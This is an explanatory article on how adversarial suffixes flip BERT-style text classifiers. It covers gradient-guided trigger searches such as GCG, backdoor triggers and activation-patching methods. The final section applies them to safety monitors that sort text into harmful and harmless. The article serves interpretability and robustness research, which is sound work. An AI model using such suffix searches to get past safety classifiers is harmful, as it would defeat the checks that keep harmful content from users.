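# How adversarial suffixes work inside BERT-style text classifiers

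## What is an adversarial suffix, and how does an encoder classifier read it?

An adversarial suffix is a short string of text that changes a language model's output when added to the end of an input. A search program finds the suffix by starting from filler words, swapping them for others, and keeping the swaps that push the model towards a chosen wrong answer. The result usually looks like gibberish. The text before it is unchanged, so a human judge would still give that text the same label.

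Such strings can mislead text classifiers, among other models. A text classifier assigns a passage one label from a fixed list. For a film review, the label might be positive or negative. In natural language inference, it indicates whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) reports that adding the same three words to every review cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

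Many text classifiers are fine-tuned versions of BERT, a network from Google, or of its relatives RoBERTa and DeBERTa. These are all encoders, in which every token (a word or a piece of a word) can receive information from every other token. Most chatbots and other text generators use decoders, in which information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. BERT computes its classification at the start of the sequence, so a suffix at the end can affect the result only because information also flows from later tokens to earlier ones.

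### One review, twelve layers

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT in two steps. In pre-training, they picked 15% of the tokens at random from 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, hid most of those, and adjusted the network's weights to predict them from the words on both sides. In fine-tuning, they adjusted all the weights again on labelled examples of a single task. BERT-base, the smaller of their two models, has 12 layers and 110 million weights. After fine-tuning on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews with about 67,000 training examples, it labelled 93.5% of the test sentences correctly.

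*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses the review "a real joy." as an example. A tokeniser splits the review into entries from a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. Common words are whole entries, while a rarer one such as "flightless" splits into "flight" and "##less". The tokeniser also adds the special tokens [CLS] at the front and [SEP] at the end, which makes six positions: [CLS], "a", "real", "joy", the full stop and [SEP].

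Each position gets a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors. These represent the token, its place in the sequence, and the input sentence it belongs to, since BERT can also take sentences in pairs. At this stage, "joy" would have the same vector in any review where it is the third word.

Twelve layers then update these vectors in turn. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of the two computes an update and adds it to the vector. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025), following earlier work, describes it as a communication channel that each layer can modify. After every addition, BERT brings the vector back to a standard scale, a step called layer normalisation, as in the original transformer from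 *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). A large addition therefore causes the rescaling to shrink whatever the stream held before. Write-ups often leave out this step and treat the update as a plain sum of the old vector, the attention output and the MLP output.

The attention block moves information between positions. In BERT-base it has 12 heads, which run side by side. Each head multiplies the residual vector at every position by three learned matrices and so produces three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. The head's output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values at all positions:

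$$o_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of positions, $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value at position $j$, and $d_k$ is the length of a key, which is 64. $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The index $m$ runs over all positions, so the weights from any one position add up to one. This way of turning scores into weights is called the softmax function. A query and a key that point in similar directions have a large dot product, and the exponential gives a moderately higher score a much larger weight in the average. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because the dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and very large scores make the softmax's gradient too small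 to train on effectively. Another learned matrix combines the outputs of the 12 heads into a single update of 768 numbers.

The key at "joy" helps determine how much weight the other positions give to "joy", and the value determines what they receive from it. An experimenter can change one without the other to find out which of them a suffix depends on.

The MLP works on each position by itself. For a residual vector $x$ it computes

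$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\mathrm{GELU}(xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

where $W_1$ is a learned matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, $W_2$ is a learned matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned vectors of constants. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns strongly negative ones into nearly zero. The 3,072 numbers in the middle are the activations of the layer's MLP neurons. Each neuron owns one column of $W_1$, which fixes the inputs that activate it, and one row of $W_2$, which is the vector it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. A neuron that is active on words of praise, say, adds the same vector wherever such a word stands, only more or less of it. BERT-base has 36,864 of these neurons in all.

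After the twelfth layer, the classifier uses only the vector at [CLS]. Devlin and colleagues call this vector $C$ and multiply it by a matrix with one row per label, so a film-review classifier with two labels has two rows. The two products are the logits, the raw scores of the labels, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Those two rows, 1,536 numbers in total, are the only weights that fine-tuning adds to the network. The predicted label depends on the difference between the two logits, so a suffix succeeds if it moves $C$ far enough along one direction in a 768-dimensional space, whatever else it does to the vector.

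### What a string at the end can reach

Suppose somebody inserts a three-token suffix between the full stop and [SEP], lengthening the sequence from six positions to nine. [CLS], "a", "real", "joy" and the full stop keep their positions, so their starting vectors are unchanged, while [SEP] moves along by three. (A string at the front would shift every word of the review, making the comparison harder.) Any later difference at [CLS] must come through attention, because no other part of the network carries information between positions.

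The suffix can affect the [CLS] position in the first layer. The head compares the query at [CLS] with the keys of all nine positions, then uses the scores to compute a weighted average of their values, including those of the three suffix tokens. If all nine scores are equal, the suffix gets a third of the weight. In an invented example where each suffix token scores 3 and each of the other six scores 0, the suffix gets 91%, since $e^3$ is about 20. In this layer, the suffix's keys and values depend only on its tokens and their positions. From the second layer on, they also reflect information the suffix positions have taken in from the review.

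The suffix can affect [CLS] directly, when [CLS] attends to it, or indirectly through "joy". In the indirect route, the position of "joy" attends to the suffix in an early layer, which changes its vector, and [CLS] attends to the changed vector in a later layer. The classifier uses only the [CLS] vector after layer 12, so a change at "joy" must happen by the end of layer 11 to affect the result.

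Decoders block most of these paths with a causal mask. In the decoder of Vaswani and colleagues, the mask sets the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their attention weights become zero. Devlin and colleagues describe BERT-base and OpenAI's first GPT model as nearly identical in architecture apart from the masking. In a decoder, suffix tokens can influence only themselves and later tokens, so the activations at the words of the review are exactly the same with or without the suffix.

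Decoder classifiers also have their readout, the position from which the network computes the label, in a different place from BERT's. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) built classifiers from three decoders (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Pythia-1.4B) and attached the output layer to the last token. A suffix is at or right next to that position, whereas in BERT it is at the opposite end of the text from [CLS], and its signal has to travel back across the text. Much of the research on how optimised strings work inside a network uses decoders, and this difference is enough reason to retest each finding before applying it to BERT.

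### Triggers, backdoors and typos

Trigger is the general word for an added string that changes the output, wherever in the input it stands. An adversarial suffix is a trigger at the end. A trigger is universal if one and the same string works on many inputs, and Wallace and colleagues, who defined the term, write the goal of the search as

$$\arg\min_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,L(\tilde y, f(x;s))\,\big]$$

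The attacker searches for the string $s$ that gives the lowest average loss $L$ for the target label $\tilde y$ when the model $f$ receives an input $x$ from the dataset $D$ with $s$ attached. The loss is low when the model gives the target label a high probability. A universal suffix cannot depend on an oddity of one particular review, as a suffix made for that review could. Wallace and colleagues therefore value such triggers for analysis, because they expose general patterns in the model's behavior, including its reliance on biases in the training data.

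Their numbers may not carry over to suffixes on BERT, because the sentiment classifier was a Bi-LSTM, an older type of network that processes words one after another in both directions, and the trigger was placed before the review. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers were more effective. In the positive-to-negative attack, accuracy was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

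A trigger counts as adversarial only if the text's true label stays the same when the trigger is added, and a success rate means little until somebody has checked that. Wallace and colleagues therefore used a word list to keep sentiment words out of the search. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, ran the same method on film reviews and got "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 9%. Their hand-picked "bad bad bad" cut it to 38%. Neither string is clearly meaningless, and a person who saw one in front of a rave review might hesitate too. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports a clearer case with RoBERTa, where the most potent triggers were often negations such as "not" and "nowhere", which change what the text claims and so make the "wrong" label right.

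A backdoor trigger can look the same as an adversarial suffix from the outside, but it works because somebody trained the model to respond to it, typically with poisoned examples. *Beyond Native Success* (2026) describes a recent case in CLIP, a system that matches images with texts. The attackers retrain only the text encoder, so that when a text contains the trigger, its embedding is close to that of a target text they chose. They also add training penalties that keep the embeddings of clean texts where they were. Explaining such a trigger requires finding what the tampering left behind. An adversarial suffix works on a model that nobody has tampered with, so whatever it exploits came from ordinary training.

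Typos and word substitutions, by contrast, alter the text itself. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) changed the last letter of "mood" in a news item, and a character-level classifier went from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech". Such changes barely affected human judges' median accuracy, which fell from 87.49% on clean texts to 85.71% on altered ones. Swapping whole words proved much harder. The researchers required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they left function words alone. Under those rules, one or two swaps changed the classifier's label for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

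Suffixes are a cleaner case than substitutions for explaining why a classifier's label changes. A substitution removes some of the evidence for the old label, whereas a suffix changes the label even though all of that evidence remains in the input unchanged.

### How a search finds the string

Suppose an attacker wants a universal suffix that makes the classifier label positive reviews as negative. The search starts with a dummy suffix, such as "the the the", attached to a batch of positive reviews. The attacker tries to minimize the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to "negative". A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token suffixes. Even testing only the single-token swaps would mean running the batch through the network about 90,000 times at each step.

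A gradient offers a short cut. One backward pass through the network, from the loss at the readout down to the embedding of a suffix token, shows how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each of the 768 numbers. From that follows an estimate for any swap:

$$\Delta L\approx(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_{\text{old}}}L$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the change in the loss, $e_{\text{old}}$ is the embedding of the present token, $e_{\text{new}}$ is the embedding of a candidate, and $\nabla_{e_{\text{old}}}L$ is the gradient of the loss at the present embedding. For a two-dimensional example, suppose the old embedding is (0.2, 0.4) and the gradient is (−3, 1). A candidate at (0.6, 0.3) differs from the old token by (0.4, −0.1), so the estimated change in loss is −1.2 − 0.1 = −1.3, which makes it a promising swap. A candidate at (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.3 + 0.5 = +0.8, so the search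 skips it. The term with $e_{\text{old}}$ is the same for every candidate, so the program can rank candidates using only the dot product of each embedding in the vocabulary with the gradient. Wallace and colleagues note that this takes less computation than one forward pass for all the models they consider.

The idea comes from HotFlip. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed single characters to raise the loss on the correct label, and estimated the best change with one forward and one backward pass. Wallace and colleagues applied the method to added tokens. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs to find a token that would work on many reviews, and aimed for a chosen target label.

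The estimate is often wrong, though, because a gradient describes the loss only near the old embedding, and a different token may lie far away, where the slope has changed. So the practical methods use the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then run the network to measure the loss each one produces. Wallace and colleagues use beam search, which goes through the suffix from left to right, tries the best-ranked candidates at each position, and keeps the few partial solutions with the lowest measured loss. Shin and colleagues pick one position at a time, shortlist 10 to 100 tokens for it, and test each one.

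Shin and colleagues searched for strings that improve classification. They used BERT and RoBERTa without fine-tuning, placed a blank after each film review, and inferred the sentiment from the words the model predicted for the blank. With the hand-written prompt "this movie was" before the blank, RoBERTa reached 85.2% accuracy on the SST-2 test set. With "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" instead, it reached 91.4%. BERT improved from 63.2% to 82.3% with a string from the same search. An encoder can evidently respond to near-gibberish systematically enough for such strings to steer it towards right answers as well as wrong ones, which counts against the idea that they merely confuse it.

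Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the version that most later work uses. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced it for decoders. One step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at every suffix position and shortlist the most promising replacement tokens for each.
2. Draw a random batch of single swaps from all these shortlists together.
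3. Run the network on every suffix in the batch and measure the exact loss.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start again.

Shin and colleagues had already used exact testing in AutoPrompt before GCG appeared in 2023. GCG compares candidate swaps across all positions, whereas AutoPrompt chooses one position beforehand. The GCG paper calls this a "seemingly minor change".

GCG was still a standard tool in 2025 and 2026. Melamed et al. used it to optimise prompts for 17 open decoder models and found that the resulting strings rely on tokens that are rare in the training data. He et al. attacked their decoder classifiers with GCG and compared it with a much cruder method that repeatedly samples random tokens for the suffix. On IMDB film reviews with no defence, GCG succeeded in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, and random sampling succeeded in 73% to 98%.

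The second figure would be surprising if only a precisely chosen suffix could work. But random sampling gets many tries, and He and colleagues suspect that it exploits a general tendency of their classifiers to shift from negative to positive. The suffix is also right at the position where these models read out the label, which may make the attack easier than it would be in BERT. Even so, a high success rate for GCG is weak evidence that the attack needs a special string. Finding out what a string does requires examining the network's internals.

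A search like GCG returns only a string and a loss. It doesn't show how three or ten meaningless tokens change the label inside the classifier: which neurons become active at the suffix, what they add to the residual stream, and how that reaches the [CLS] vector at the start of the text. Researchers have begun to study these steps in encoders. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, traces GCG suffixes through four BERT-family classifiers and reports a signal that forms early at the suffix positions and then spreads to the other positions.

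## How can one tell which activations cause the changed label?

Adding a suffix changes almost every activation in an encoder classifier, because every position can attend to the suffix. Many of those changes may not affect the label. The ICML paper's account, in which a signal forms at the suffix positions and then spreads, is a causal claim, so a list of changed activations can't support it.

Activation patching directly tests whether an activation causes the changed label. A researcher copies one activation from one run of the network into another, lets the later layers compute as usual, and checks the effect on the output. Researchers also call this an interchange intervention or causal tracing.

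### Two suffixes, three runs

Take the review "a real joy." again, with a three-token suffix that makes a sentiment classifier label it negative. The procedure adapts the three runs that Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*:

1. Run the classifier on the review with the adversarial suffix and record the logits. This is the attack run.
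2. Run it on the same review with a harmless three-token suffix and save the activations. This is the control run.
3. Run the attack input again, but overwrite one activation with the saved value from the control run. It might be the output of the fourth layer's MLP at the second suffix token.

The researcher then calculates the logit difference in the patched run, here the logit of "negative" minus that of "positive", and compares it with the difference in the other two runs. If the adversarial signal passes through the copied activation, the difference moves towards its value in the control run. The researcher repeats this for other activations and averages the results over many reviews to map where the signal matters.

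The control input should match the attack input in number of tokens, not words. The review without a suffix has six tokens and the attack input has nine, so there is nothing to copy into the last three positions. *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a 2026 study of how language models recover from damaged inputs, excludes pairs with different token counts for this reason. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score chatbot answers, instead cuts the saved activations to length and copies the shared beginning. With our unsuffixed review, that would replace the first suffix token's vector with that of [SEP].

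The control's content matters as well as its length. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching can only reveal activations that process the difference between the two inputs. In their example, patching activations from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" locates those that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the same prompt locates those that process the language. An attack input is longer than a bare review, contains odd tokens, and contains the particular tokens that flip the label. The control "the the the" removes the difference in length, and three random rare tokens remove most of the difference in oddness.

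Scrambling the adversarial suffix gives an even closer match, because the control then contains the same tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a decoder with a backdoor, a nine-token Latin trigger that switches its output from English to French. Shuffling the nine tokens made a usable control, but when only the trigger's three words were rearranged, four of the five new orders still switched the language at least 96% of the time. A scrambled suffix is therefore a control only if the classifier still labels the review positive, which takes one run to check.

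### Restoring and inserting

The steps above copy an activation from the control run into the attack run, which can be called restoring. If the label returns to positive, the activation it replaced was necessary for the flip. A researcher can also copy an activation from the attack run into the control run, which can be called inserting. If the label turns negative even though the input contains only the harmless suffix, the inserted activation was sufficient to cause the flip.

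Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction noising and the second denoising. The names can be confusing here because their "clean" run is the one that shows the behaviour under study, which in this case is the attacked run.

Restoring clean activations in the attacked run can identify different attention heads than inserting attacked activations into the clean run. Suppose two heads carry the signal to [CLS] and the label flips only when both do. Restoring either head undoes the flip, but inserting only one doesn't cause it. If either head is enough to flip the label, inserting one causes the flip, but restoring one doesn't undo it because the other still carries the signal. A study that patches single heads in only one direction will miss the heads in one of these cases.

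An activation can also be sufficient to flip the label for a trivial reason. Inserting the final [CLS] vector from the attack run always flips the label, because the classifier computes its logits from that vector alone, so the flip does not show where the signal came from. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Inserting single activations finds only the neuron, because its activation already reflects the results of the earlier steps. Restoring finds the neuron, the head and the embeddings of both words.

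### How much of the effect a patch removes

Let $D$ be the logit of the wrong label minus the logit of the right one. For restoring, the recovery score is

$$R=\frac{D_{\text{attack}}-D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{attack}}-D_{\text{control}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it returned the difference to its control value. Suppose $D$ is +3 with the adversarial suffix, −2 with the control and +0.5 after the patch. Then $R=(3-0.5)/(3+2)=0.5$, so the patch removed half the effect. For inserting, the numerator becomes $D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{control}}$.

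The label is still wrong after the patch, since +0.5 is above zero, so a researcher who counted only flipped labels would conclude that the patch did nothing. Probabilities also distort the result. The probability of "negative" is 95% in the attack run, 62% after the patch and 12% in the control run, which would make the recovery 40%. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences because each component adds a vector to the residual stream, which changes the difference by roughly the same amount whatever the other components have added.

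But a patch can improve the logit difference simply by breaking the network, which tends to bring the two logits closer together. In the example, a patch that made them equal would give $R=(3-0)/5=0.6$, a higher score than the patch that removed half of the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the logits separately. Another useful check is to patch between two different control runs, where a harmless patch leaves $D$ near −2 and a damaging one raises it. Language inference also has a third label to watch, which a difference between two logits leaves out.

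Scores can fall below 0% or above 100%. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) patched the adjective and verb positions in film reviews. In one layer of the decoder Pythia-410m, this moved the output 120% as far as replacing the whole input did, so a mixture of two runs can evidently produce a stronger output than either run. Kulumba and colleagues got scores of −5% to −20% for most of the middle MLPs in their decoder, which they attribute to the mismatch between the copied activation and its surroundings rather than to any MLP counteracting the trigger.

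Copying the residual vectors at every position of one layer must give a patching score of exactly 1, because the next layer has no other input. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this for inputs with equal length, aligned positions and the same padding. A program that reports 0.97 for such inputs therefore has a bug.

### Positions, layers, neurons and heads

A researcher can copy a whole residual vector or a single number. For the nine-position input in BERT-base, the choices look like this:

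| Copied activation | Possible patches per review | What the patch can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Residual vector at one position after one layer | 108 | The positions that hold the signal at each depth |
| Query, key or value of one head at one position | 3,888 | Whether a head depends on where attention goes or on what it passes on |
| One MLP neuron at one position | 331,776 | The neurons that write the signal |

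Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches. The most informative one for a suffix copies all three suffix positions together, one layer at a time. Its recovery score is 1 before the first layer, because the attack and control inputs differ only at those positions. If the score is close to zero after, for example, layer 8, the information that later layers use from the suffix has already reached the non-suffix positions. Copying the non-suffix positions should show the opposite trend, though the two scores need not add up to 1.

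Testing positions in groups matters more in an encoder than in a decoder. Kulumba and colleagues could remove their trigger's effect by corrupting only the last position, because their decoder gathers the signal and predicts the next word there. An encoder doesn't need to gather the signal in one position until the final layer. A suffix can send the same signal to [CLS], "joy" and the full stop at once, so restoring only one of them leaves the other copies in place.

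*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats the query, key and value at each position in an attention head as separate targets for patching. Copying the control's key into a suffix position changes the attention weights but keeps the attack's value, while copying the control's value keeps the attack's attention weights. Copying the query at "joy" has no effect in the first layer, because "joy" has the same query in both runs. That result would not show whether the head matters, so Kramár and colleagues also patch each head's output.

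Overwriting an MLP neuron changes only how much of its fixed vector the layer adds to the residual stream at that position.

All these patches affect everything downstream, so they don't show whether the suffix reaches [CLS] directly or through "joy". Path patching distinguishes the two routes by giving the copied activation to one later component and the original value to all the others. If [CLS] changes when only its own attention head receives the attack's keys and values, the suffix can reach it directly. If [CLS] changes only when the patch also reaches "joy", the signal goes through "joy".

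### A faster estimate from gradients

Patching every neuron in the table for 500 reviews would take about 166 million runs. Larger models would need far more. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind decoder. Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with a calculation.

Let $a$ be the activation at one place, and let $D(a)$ be the logit difference when that place holds $a$ and the network recomputes everything after it. Write $a_A$ for the activation in the attack run and $a_C$ for the one in the control run. A Taylor expansion around the attack run gives

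$$D(a_C)=D(a_A)+(a_C-a_A)^{\top}\nabla D(a_A)+\tfrac12(a_C-a_A)^{\top}H\,(a_C-a_A)+\dots$$

where $\nabla D$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

$$\Delta D\approx(a_C-a_A)^{\top}\nabla D(a_A)$$

Attackers use a formula of the same form to choose replacement tokens, with embeddings in place of activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.1 in the attack run and 0.1 in the control run, and the gradient is 0.3. The estimated effect of restoring the activation to 0.1 is −2 × 0.3 = −0.6, or 12% of the gap of 5 in the earlier example. One backward pass produces the gradients for every activation, so all 331,776 neuron estimates require only two forward passes and one backward pass.

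Kramár and colleagues rank activations by these estimates, then patch only the highest-ranked ones to measure their actual effects. This reveals any estimates that were too high, but an activation whose estimate is wrongly close to zero is never patched, so underestimates are the errors that matter most.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the idea to edges, the connections through which one component's output enters a later component. Edge attribution patching scores each edge by multiplying the change in that output by the gradient at the receiving end, then keeps the edges with the largest scores. The researchers compared the resulting circuits with circuits worked out by hand for three tasks. On two of the tasks, the match was better than that of an older automated method that patches edges one at a time.

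The estimates were much less reliable for the size of the effects. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects, and Syed and colleagues conclude that they overstated the effects by about a factor of two. The method also fails outright if the metric's gradient is zero in the unpatched run, as it is for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unpatched output, which is at its minimum there.

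Edge attribution patching can be applied to encoders as well as decoders. Walkowiak, Klonowski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages*, used a variant of the method on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, to find the components that handle word endings. Their attacks replaced or misspelt existing words, so the study provides little evidence about adversarial suffixes.

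### When attention is saturated

Suppose one suffix token's key gives it a score of 6 for some query, and four other tokens score 0. The suffix token's attention weight is

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+4}\approx0.990$$

Restoring the key resets the score to 0. All five tokens then have equal weights of 0.2, so the suffix token's weight changes by −0.790. The gradient estimate of this change is only about −0.058, less than a thirteenth of the true value. It is the change in score, −6, multiplied by the slope of the softmax weight with respect to its own score, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.990 × 0.0098, or about 0.0097.

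The reason is that the softmax is almost flat at a score of 6. Lowering the score slightly would barely reduce the weight, and the gradient measures only slight changes. At the control run's score of 0, the slope is 0.16, which gives an estimate of +0.96 for inserting the key. That is too high, but much closer to the true value of +0.790.

This error is a particular problem for adversarial suffixes. If a suffix works by taking most of a head's attention, the estimate is worst for the suffix's keys. The estimates for values don't have this error, because the head's output depends linearly on the values once the attention weights are fixed. A researcher who relied on plain attribution patching could therefore conclude that the suffix's values matter and its keys don't, even if the keys were the main cause of the changed label.

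Kramár and colleagues correct this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after the softmax. The correction for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two extra forward passes.

Another remedy, called integrated gradients, is to average the slope at several points between the two runs. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, a 2024 paper on a non-transformer language model, describes how to do this with edges by applying every patch only part of the way. In the example above, averaging the slopes at the scores 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, with half weight for the two ends, gives an estimate of −0.78. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes integrated gradients as a way to make the circuits found by edge attribution patching more faithful to the model.

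Cancellation can also make the gradient underestimate a neuron's effect. Suppose restoring a neuron changes $D$ by −1.0 through one route and by +0.8 through another, for a total of −0.2. If the gradient overestimates the second route by a quarter, the estimated total is zero and the neuron appears to have no effect. To reduce such cancellation, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the results, which would take 12 backward passes in BERT-base. On the decoder Pythia-12B, this recovered some important neurons, while most of the improvement for attention heads came from the softmax correction.

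BERT's layer normalisation may add to the error in the gradient estimates. Kramár and colleagues cite an earlier warning that gradients approximate this rescaling less well when a patch replaces something large, such as a whole residual vector. But each review has only 108 residual vectors, so a researcher can measure the effect of patching each one exactly and use the estimates only for the neurons.

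### States the network never reaches by itself

Even an exact patch puts the network in an artificial state, with most activations computed from one input and a few from another. Later layers may respond in ways they never would on real text.

Zhang and Nanda found that a common method that needs no control text, adding strong random noise to the embeddings of important tokens, can disrupt a model's normal attention pattern. They tested GPT-2 small, a decoder, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Certain heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. When the researchers swapped in a different name instead, the heads kept their normal pattern, with the roles of the names exchanged. They recommend using replacement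 tokens rather than noise wherever possible, which here means using a control suffix.

Using real text in both runs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several standard interventions push activations away from their natural distribution. Sometimes this shift has no effect on the later layers. At other times the patch activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, and the output changes for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works. The paper proposes a training penalty that keeps patched states closer to natural ones, but tests it only in simple settings and offers no general method for recognising the harmful cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

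An input with an adversarial suffix is already unlike ordinary reviews, so a sensible way to judge whether patched activations are "natural" is to compare them with activations from the unpatched attack and control runs. If a patch makes later activations much larger than in either run, its effect on the label is weak evidence about the attack.

### Backup components

Some components become active when another one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite measurements in decoders where such backups replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. Suppose $D$ differs by 5 logits between attack and control, and one head contributes 2 of them. Its recovery score should be 0.4, but with that much compensation, restoring the head lowers $D$ by only 0.6 and the score is 0.12.

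To uncover the missing part, a researcher can restore the head together with its suspected backups, try inserting activations as well as restoring them, or hold the later heads at their attack-run values so that they can't compensate. The 70% figure may not carry over to fine-tuned encoders, so it would be useful to check whether they have backups of similar strength.

### Directions that seem to carry the signal

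A researcher may want to copy only part of a vector, such as one direction that seems to encode the attack. For a unit vector $v$, inserting that direction into the control run gives

$$a_{\text{patched}}=a_C+\big((a_A-a_C)^{\top}v\big)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how copying activations along a single direction can create an effect that the network doesn't have. Take a vector of two numbers. The first is 1 in the attack run and 0 in the control run, but no later component uses it. The second affects the label, but it is 0 in both runs. Copying the whole vector from the attack run into the control run therefore doesn't change the label. Copying only along the diagonal direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ produces (0.5, 0.5). This raises the second number from 0 to 0.5, which can flip the label even though the real attack doesn't change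 that number.

MLP activations offer many opportunities for such accidents. In BERT-base, $W_2$ maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the activations have no effect on the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues consider patches to the residual stream itself less prone to the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues reject the dormant-pathway explanation of Makelov and colleagues' examples.

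Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest comparing every partial patch with a patch of the whole vector at the same place, which doesn't require settling the dispute. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small decoder, a direction trained to flip the sentiment of film reviews moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across their experiments, most of this excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the true effect instead of to produce the largest possible one. They also prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

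The same arithmetic applies to groups of neurons. Suppose inserting the activations of three neurons at a suffix position changes $D$ by +2, +1 and −2. Together they contribute +1, but a researcher who ranks them by how much each increases $D$ and inserts only the top two will measure +3. Inserting the whole layer's activations at that position shows the attack's net effect there.

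## Where in the network does the adversarial signal form?

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* traces the adversarial signal to early-layer MLPs at the suffix positions. The researchers applied activation patching and attribution patching to four BERT-family safety classifiers, which sort text into harmful and harmless, under attack from GCG suffixes. They report a consistent two-stage circuit in which the early-layer MLPs first build what the paper calls a payload, and attention then carries it to the rest of the text.

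The paper's abstract doesn't name the four classifiers or give layer numbers, effect sizes or the number of attacks. So "early" could mean layer 1 or layer 4 of 12, and the payload could account for almost all of the change in the logits or a third of it.

The signal has to start at the suffix positions, because the attack run and the control run differ only there before the first layer. The more informative claim is that the MLPs at those positions contribute something necessary for the classifier to change its label.

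### How neurons could build a payload

Each MLP neuron adds its fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Let $u$ be a direction that favours the wrong label once it reaches [CLS]. The payload at suffix position $t$, measured along $u$, is

$$p_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3072}a_k(x_t)\,(w_k\cdot u)$$

where $a_k(x_t)$ is the activation of neuron $k$ for the residual vector $x_t$, and $w_k$ is that neuron's output vector. Suppose three neurons respond to a suffix token, with activations of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and their output vectors have components of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 along $u$. Together they add 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0. None of them contributes more than 0.4, and a neuron with a strong activation can matter as little as one with a weak activation if its output vector points mostly elsewhere.

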